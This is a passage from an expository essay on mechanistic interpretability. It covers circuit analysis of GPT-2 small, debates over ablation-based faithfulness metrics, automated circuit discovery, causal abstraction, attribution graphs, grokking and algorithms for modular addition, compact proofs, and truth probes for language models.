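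The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | the word after the first "John" | record there that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | pass on the same position, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
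| S-inhibition heads | the last word | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | the last word | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | the last word | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | the last word | take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

Nobody could have learned this from the model's answers alone. The simple rule does not involve positions, and it does not explain why some heads push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that the negative name movers limit the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong, but they did not test this.

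"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit as a whole by ablating every head outside it and measuring the logit difference again. The difference fell by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1 of the full model. A circuit can therefore score better on this test even though it omits known parts of the mechanism.

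They had anticipated this kind of problem. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them still gets a perfect score. They therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should still perform alike after any set of heads is removed from both. There are too many sets to check them all. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads left only a small gap between the two, but a search for the worst sets found some that left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation.

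The circuit also includes only attention heads. The MLPs stayed in place throughout, and ablating all of them after the first layer destroys the behaviour. So 87% is the share these heads recover with the MLPs intact.

### What the percentage measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) object in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the percentage depends heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation. They list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to substitute, and whether to distinguish between positions in the prompt. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

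Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections between heads but had tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections gave much higher scores. The test that best fits the original hypothesis also keeps to the positions specified in the circuit. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with those from single prompts instead of averages, and when they ignored positions.

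Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, while the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.65 for the circuit and 2.05 for the model, or 80%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gives substantially higher scores on the real data.

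Researchers traced part of the problem to an ambiguity in what it means for a connection to matter, using tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms. One of these transformers computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation, which sets the connection's activation to zero, destroys this information and makes the connection seem essential, whereas substituting an activation from another input preserves the information and makes the connection seem irrelevant. Earlier researchers had judged three search methods by zero ablation, although the methods themselves substituted activations from other inputs, and concluded that the methods made mistakes. When judged by substitution, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

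Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 small outputs a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and wants to know how it picks the right name. This is a reasonable answer to much of the disagreement between methods, and it is compatible with the mechanisms view, because the boundaries of Cartwright's machines also depend on what one is trying to explain.

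Their finding that the circuit's score varied widely from prompt to prompt, even with the method held fixed, is harder to accommodate. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely favours either name, because the percentage then involves dividing by a number close to zero. Without these extremes, the circuit still matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Because failures happen on particular inputs, an average is a poor guide to where a regularity will fail.

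### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues' method took a lot of human effort, and a model has many more connections than heads. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Most automated methods follow the same workflow: choose a behaviour and a way to score it, describe the model as a graph of components and connections, and remove connections as long as the behaviour persists.

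A method called ACDC does this one connection at a time. It starts at the output and works backwards, giving each connection the activation from a corrupted prompt, one altered so that the right answer changes. If the score changes by less than a chosen threshold, the connection goes. This needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For the connection from component i to component j, the estimate is

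s(i,j) ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_clean − h_corrupt)

where h is what the connection carries on each prompt and ∂M/∂h is how fast the score M changes as h changes. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, are enough for the whole graph. The estimate treats the model as if its response were a straight line, so it can be badly wrong where the response curves or where two connections matter only together.

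In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues instead use gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, to learn which connections can be removed. According to Barez and colleagues, methods of this type usually find smaller circuits, but the result can depend on settings such as the learning rate. Earlier methods treated a component as equally relevant at every position, so they could not represent a head that matters only at the second "John". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends edge attribution patching to treat positions separately, even when prompts differ in length.

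Khadka trained a single system to prune connections for twelve tasks and then applied it, without more training, to seven others. For "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he", the system kept 628 connections, and the resulting circuit included all seven attention heads that earlier researchers had identified. The system's circuits were larger and took more compute to find than circuits found by searching separately for each task. Khadka also checked that ablating the circuits destroyed the behaviours and that random circuits of the same size did not reproduce them.

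These checks are useful, but agreement with earlier circuits is weaker evidence than it seems, because the earlier researchers found those circuits by similar interventions. Khadka also points out that the system automates only the search. A list of 628 connections doesn't specify an algorithm, so someone still has to work out what each component computes, which was the most informative part of Wang and colleagues' study.

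### Causal abstraction

A more demanding approach starts from an algorithm and tests whether the network implements it. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with questions of the form "Does the following item cost between $L and $U?" A natural algorithm computes two intermediate results, whether the price is above L and whether it is below U, and answers yes if both are true.

In an invented example, a network answers two questions about an item that costs $5. The first is whether it costs between $1 and $4. The answer is no, because the price is above the lower limit but not below the upper one. The second is whether it costs between $6 and $9. The answer is again no, because the price is below the upper limit but not above the lower one. A researcher has a hypothesis about where the network stores whether the price is below the upper limit. She runs the network on the first question but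 replaces the value at that location with the one from the second question. According to the algorithm, both conditions now hold, so the answer should change to yes.

This is an interchange intervention. It is a strong test because neither question gets the answer "yes" on its own, so the network couldn't have produced it by copying the second question's answer. If swaps like this always have the effect the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. Guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no task, so the accuracy needs to be well above that.

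Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by replacing activations with those from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, the behaviour should stay the same.

All this requires knowing where the network stores the fact. It may not be in any single component, and researchers have evidence that networks often store information along directions in the space of activations. Distributed alignment search therefore learns the location. Let r_base be an activation on the first input and r_src the same activation on the second. The method replaces r_base with

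r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_src

Here I is the identity matrix, and Q is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one. Multiplying by QᵀQ keeps the part of an activation that lies along those directions, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. So r_new has the second input's values along the chosen directions and the first input's values everywhere else. The method adjusts Q to minimise the average of

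−log p(the answer the algorithm predicts)

where p is the probability that the network gives to that answer after the swap. The network's own weights don't change.

### Dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search chooses directions along which swapping activations has the desired effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that a direction can have this effect even though the network never uses it. The effect comes from combining two unrelated directions.

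Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second would change the output if it were 1, but it is 0 on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Neither does anything in normal operation:

A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0)

Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Along a single direction, the formula above becomes

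B_patched = B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B measure how far A and B lie along v. They are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the difference is √2 and the patch adds (1, 1). The result is (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes as if the researcher had found where the network stores the difference between A and B. The patch has instead created a pathway. It resembles the reverse fink, the device that makes a dead wire live when something touches it.

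MLPs are a likely place for this to happen. The activations inside an MLP affect the rest of the network only through one matrix, which maps many directions to zero. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They applied distributed alignment search to an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit, and found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names.

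They found a similar problem with factual recall. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the model's weights, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. This may explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact in layers where the model didn't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the word "illusion". They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' technical definition of an illusion, so the definition would reject explanations that both sides want to keep. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

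The algebra of the example holds whoever is right about this. Patching the whole component can suggest the problem but can't confirm it. In the example, replacing all of B with A gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, so a part has more effect than the whole, which is suspicious. But the same thing would happen if the network really used two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

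They still see a use for patching directions. They found another direction for the positions of the names, this time where the earlier circuit analysis led them to expect it, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They also argue that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the problem. Besides showing that patching a direction changes the output, a researcher needs to show which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read from it.

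### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large units that do many unrelated jobs, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, therefore builds circuits out of smaller units called features. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital".

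Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but the replacement still often behaves differently from the model it is supposed to explain.

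To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed. The outputs now match exactly, but only because the correction forces them to, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. They then draw a graph with arrows between features. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

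A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so they prune it to those with the most influence on the output.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the last three words of the name to features for that word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". In another, the model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and another from Jordan's name to features for basketball. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features at the start of each path in the original model. Either suppression strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other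 path, as the graph predicts.

Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second, as calculated from the graph, had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the replacement model and the original changed in similar directions, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, later replicated and extended the method.

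Because the graph holds attention fixed, it shows what information moves from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" seems to do almost nothing, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by influencing attention. This limitation would matter more for the indirect-object circuit, in which the central step is some heads turning the name movers' attention away from "John". A graph with fixed attention would show "Mary" reaching the output without showing why the model chose "Mary".

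An attribution graph also explains only one of the many answers that a regularity covers. Ameisen and colleagues tried to generalize beyond single answers by calculating the connections between features independently of any prompt. Many of the strongest connections made no sense, because they joined features that are never active together on ordinary text. Giving more weight to features that are often active together made the results much easier to interpret. But this correction has a drawback for predicting failures, because it discounts connections that don't matter on familiar text, and an unusual input might activate both features at once.

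## A fully analysed example: modular addition

The indirect-object circuit leaves GPT-2 small's MLPs unexplained. The best evidence for the mechanisms view comes from much smaller networks that researchers have trained on a single task and analysed almost completely. The task they use most often is modular addition. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. We add hours on a clock the same way, modulo 12.

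### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. After about 1,400 passes through these examples it had memorised the answers, but it still did badly on the other questions. Thousands more passes brought almost no visible change. Then, at around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%.

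*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had already reported this delayed jump and named it. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it even in linear regression. The delay depends on how much data the network gets. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised without a delay if they trained on at least 60% of the questions, while those trained on 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 passes.

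### Addition as rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds by moving around a circle. Each number n goes at angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Counting from 0 to 113 makes k full turns, so subtracting 113 from a sum doesn't change its angle. Adding the angles of two numbers therefore gives the angle of their sum modulo 113.

The network starts with an embedding, a learned list of numbers for each token, which supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the inputs a and b. The attention heads and the MLP combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

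cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights then compute a score for every candidate answer c from a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is only a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when c is the right answer.

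For 60 + 70 with k = 14, the embedding gives cos(60w) = −0.914, sin(60w) = 0.405, cos(70w) = −0.468 and sin(70w) = −0.884. The first two identities then give 0.786 for the cosine of the sum and 0.619 for its sine. cos(17w) and sin(17w) have the same values, so the correct answer, 17, scores 0.786² + 0.619², which is 1 apart from rounding. The wrong answer 9 scores 0.998, so a small amount of noise could rank it above 17.

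The network avoids this by adding up the scores from several frequencies. The one that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, the scores for three candidates are:

| Frequency k | c = 17 (right) | c = 9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
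| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

All the waves peak together at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. No wrong answer gets a higher total than 2.59.

### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues noticed that many quantities in the network rise and fall regularly as the inputs increase. They therefore used Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves of different frequencies. There are 56 distinct frequencies, since frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosine. The embedding had significant content at only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those.

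They then examined the weights and found that the map from the MLP's neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the MLP's activations should follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), and these formulas account for 93% to 98% of the variation. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

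Ablations also gave the expected results. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

The description gives more accurate sums than the network does, so it must leave out something that the network computes. What it leaves out looks like noise, because removing it improves accuracy. The evidence for this description is much stronger than the evidence for the indirect-object circuit, which failed the hardest of its completeness tests.

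The same algorithm turned up in four more networks trained from different random seeds. Each used three or four frequencies, but the frequencies differed between networks. A researcher who knows the algorithm therefore knows what to look for in another network, but still has to find which frequencies it uses.

The first two identities require multiplication, but a transformer mostly computes weighted sums, so it remained unclear how the network multiplies. Attention can supply some of the products, because a head multiplies the information at a position by the share of attention it gives to that position, and both depend on the input. Two of the four heads seem to do this. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Nanda and colleagues never explained how the MLP produces its part of the result. They had shown only that its output fits the formula.

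### Watching the mechanism form

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should hardly depend on five particular frequencies, so a rise in excluded loss means the network has begun to use the algorithm even on questions it had memorised.

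Excluded loss began to rise after about 1,400 passes, and restricted loss began to fall. Ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and test questions until about 9,400 passes. The algorithm was therefore forming for some 8,000 passes while the network's answers showed almost no sign of it. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. Most of the basis for correct addition was already in place by then, but the memorised solution had kept it from showing.

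This is good evidence that a network's internals can reveal a change before its behaviour does, but it isn't yet a forecast. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots. Nanda and colleagues got similar results without knowing the final five frequencies, by removing each of the 56 in turn and taking the largest effect. Even this method requires knowing that the solution will consist of waves, and none of their measures predicts when the jump will come. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists several newer measures that assume nothing about the task, and argues that they detect grokking without explaining why generalisation is late. It proposes measures based on the geometry of the network's representations.

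Other recent work has revised the account of weight decay's role in training. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another method of discouraging complicated solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports the importance of weight decay in two-layer networks, where it removes the unneeded frequencies. But *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simpler model that groks without weight decay, so grokking doesn't always require it.

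The clean-up may also take longer than it first seemed. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) finds that the embedding keeps getting simpler for at least 10,000 training steps after test accuracy jumps. Researchers who measured its complexity at the jump would overestimate the final value by a factor of three to five, and could get the direction of weight decay's effect wrong.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) observes that training won't necessarily find waves just because a network can represent addition with them. It tries to explain why training does find them by deriving the waves from statistics of the training data.

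### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and argued that some networks use a different one. They trained networks to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input, which removes the heads' ability to multiply. Those networks still learned to add perfectly.

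Zhong and colleagues called the alternative the Pizza. It places a and b on a circle as before, but then takes the midpoint between them. In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front stretches or shrinks the midpoint towards the centre, and can flip it to the opposite side. So all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to work out which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, a midpoint belongs to. This needs absolute values but no multiplication of the inputs. The MLP can easily compute absolute values from its neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. The resulting scores are approximately

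|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The Clock's score is just the second factor, and the first factor is a weakness of the Pizza. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

On three circles in one of the fixed-attention networks, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Zhong and colleagues tested the weakness by reducing the embedding to a single circle. Accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts, and was 32.8% overall. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network reduced in the same way.

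So Zhong and colleagues could use the mechanism to work out where the regularity would break, but only after they had damaged the network. The intact network makes no such mistakes, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. As with the two bracket networks, you can't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza by accuracy alone.

Some networks use neither algorithm. Of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks that added perfectly, only 34% passed the paper's strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and deeper networks had circular embeddings even less often.

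McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute the contrast between Clock and Pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that all these circuits are versions of one strategy, which approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The networks do something looser, because their modulus, 113, is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set. In the worked sum, frequency 14 could barely separate 17 from 9, but frequency 35 easily ruled out 9. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of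 the modulus, and their trained networks fit this well.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They re-examined two trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind. In both, the signals reaching the MLP's neurons formed a disc, as adding the two points on the circle would produce. The Clock would have produced only the rim. So even the supposed Clock network was adding the inputs' waves at this stage, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described multiplying them.

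The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because a curved function of a sum contains products. For example, (x + y)² includes 2xy. A neuron that receives a sum and cuts off its negative part has a similar effect, so its output can fit a formula with products in it. The networks do differ, though. Zhong and colleagues found that the score for the right answer depends strongly on the difference between a and b in their Pizza example, and weakly in their Clock example. Still, if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the original analysis passed all its ablation tests even though its middle step was doubtful. Those tests strongly supported the frequencies and the formula for the output, which the newer account keeps, but provided less evidence about how the network gets from a and b to their sum.

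### From mechanisms to proofs

One way to test an explanation more strictly is to see what can be proved from it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP, each from a different random seed. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

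The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. It copies what it attends to into the output, so the largest number usually dominates. The network is most likely to make a mistake when several numbers are close in value, because the head then splits its attention more evenly among them.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy over every possible input. The obvious proof is to run the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impossible for longer sequences or bigger networks. Understanding the mechanism allows shortcuts. For example, if attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, we don't need to check each small number separately. We can assume that the small numbers interfere with the correct answer as much as any of them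 could, and check whether the network still outputs the largest number.

Where mean ablation would use an average, Gross and colleagues' proofs give the unexplained parts of the network the worst possible values, so whatever accuracy remains is certain. They wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
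|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use the division into attention, copying and direct path | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use what each part does | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Going from the second proof to the third saves much less computation and lowers the guarantee much more. Some other short proofs guaranteed less than 30% accuracy, even though the networks were almost always right.

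The strength of a short proof's guarantee depends partly on how accurate the underlying explanation is. Proofs that treat attention as depending only on a number's size generally gave better guarantees for networks in which this was closer to true, without being any longer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. The method resembles Lewis's competition between systems of laws, with proof length measuring simplicity and the guarantee measuring strength. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare rival explanations of networks trained on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Its own explanation gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs, and it concluded that the earlier explanations did not fully account for the networks'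 behaviour.

The main obstacle is noise, the small error that every approximation leaves. A proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the combined error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up. A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody can prove the errors stay small.

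*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since obtained useful guarantees for networks that do modular addition, and that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. But people have had to write the proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main barrier to proving guarantees for larger models. It tries to build proofs from automatically learned features instead.

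### How far the example reaches

Every network in these studies is tiny and has a fixed set of possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, can't take the number 114 as an input. The questions it answered after grokking were new to it but still in-distribution, and anyone can find its failures by testing all 12,769 possible questions. Mechanistic knowledge saves computation in such a setting and predicts what happens when researchers damage the network, but it can't reveal a failure that exhaustive testing would miss. Gross and colleagues' guarantees likewise cover only the inputs that the proof specifies.

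The analysis also depended on finding the right mathematical description. Earlier researchers who looked for waves in networks trained on modular multiplication reported that all frequencies were present, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) re-analyses multiplication using discrete logarithms, which turn multiplying into adding. Researchers could draw on centuries of mathematics about modular addition, but nobody has a comparable theory of refusing harmful requests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that finding waves in a modular addition network gives no reason to expect equally clean circuits for language, planning or reasoning.

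## The case for representations: directions, probes and features

Researchers still disagree about how some modular addition networks combine their two inputs, but they agree that these networks represent the numbers as waves. People who hold the representations view would expect this, because different arrangements of heads and MLPs can produce the same pattern in the activations. They therefore look for the pattern first and the arrangement that produces it later.

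The transformer's design gives some support to the case for representations. Later components read only the running sum in the residual stream, which doesn't record which head or MLP wrote which part. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add an argument from training. A text may name the Golden Gate Bridge, describe it as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or mention it in another language. A network that maps all of these to one internal pattern can predict what comes next without learning every phrasing separately. Its correct answers about the bridge would then all depend on that one pattern, even if dozens of components contributed to it.

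Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from two hypotheses about what such patterns look like. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can hold more concepts than there are numbers in its activations, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions.

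### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property from a network's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the network on many true and false statements and records the activation at one layer, usually at the last token, since only that position can draw on the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard linear form:

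p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w, the probe's estimate of the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe separates the two perfectly but in reverse.

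The w that classifies best is not always the direction that represents the property. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why. Suppose the statements also vary in some unrelated feature, and the direction for that feature is not perpendicular to the direction for truth. Training then tilts w to cancel the interference, so it no longer points along the truth direction. They propose a simpler probe that needs no training:

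θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The direction of a difference-of-means probe is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. A feature unrelated to truth cancels out if it is equally common in both groups. Marks and Tegmark found that these probes generalised as well as other kinds, and that intervening along their directions changed the model's output more.

That last comparison matters because a probe alone shows only that the information is present. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two conditions philosophers have proposed for an internal state to represent something: information (the state correlates with the thing under the relevant conditions) and use (the state drives processing and behaviour directed at the thing). Probes test for information, but testing for use requires interventions.

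The usual intervention is steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h while the network runs, giving h + αv, and observes how the behaviour changes. A more exact test replaces one represented value with another. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Their probes could tell from its activations whether there was a black tile on square e4. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a board with a white tile there. An arbitrary change to the activations would be unlikely to produce moves that fit that specific board.

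### A truth direction that failed on "not"

Researchers have tested representations of truth more thoroughly than any others. A language model can output a falsehood even when it has the information to avoid it, so a reliable way to read truth from its activations would be valuable. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data, and the results were fairly impressive.

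Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a version of Meta's LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and then tried the simplest change they could think of. They negated the statements, turning "the earth orbits the sun" into "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes in the table had trained only on affirmative statements about other subjects:

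| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | The same kind of facts, negated |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann then added affirmative science facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the probes' training data. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

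Marks and Tegmark identified the probability the model assigns to the text as one candidate for that feature. This probability had a correlation of 0.85 with truth in their statements about cities, but −0.63 in the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that completion makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked text probability would therefore look like a truth probe on affirmative statements but fail on negated ones.

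They first used patching to find where the model might represent whether a statement is true. They took a prompt asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. One group of activations that changed the answer was at the statement's last word and full stop, so they trained their probes there. They also built a control set of non-factual text with probable and improbable endings, to check that the probes were not just detecting how probable the text was.

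Some probes transferred well to very different statements. Probes trained on sentences such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with the matching "smaller than" sentences, also judged whether a Spanish word had the English meaning given. They scored 0.97 in both the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published scores with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements, which scored 0.49 on this test. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have no obvious surface feature in common.

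But probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark see a trend in which larger models represent more abstract concepts and smaller ones stay closer to the surface of the text. The scores fit this trend, though 0.55 is barely better than guessing. Training on statements that separate truth from the surface feature helped much more.

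### One direction or two

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of the failure on negation. They model the activation for a statement on topic i as

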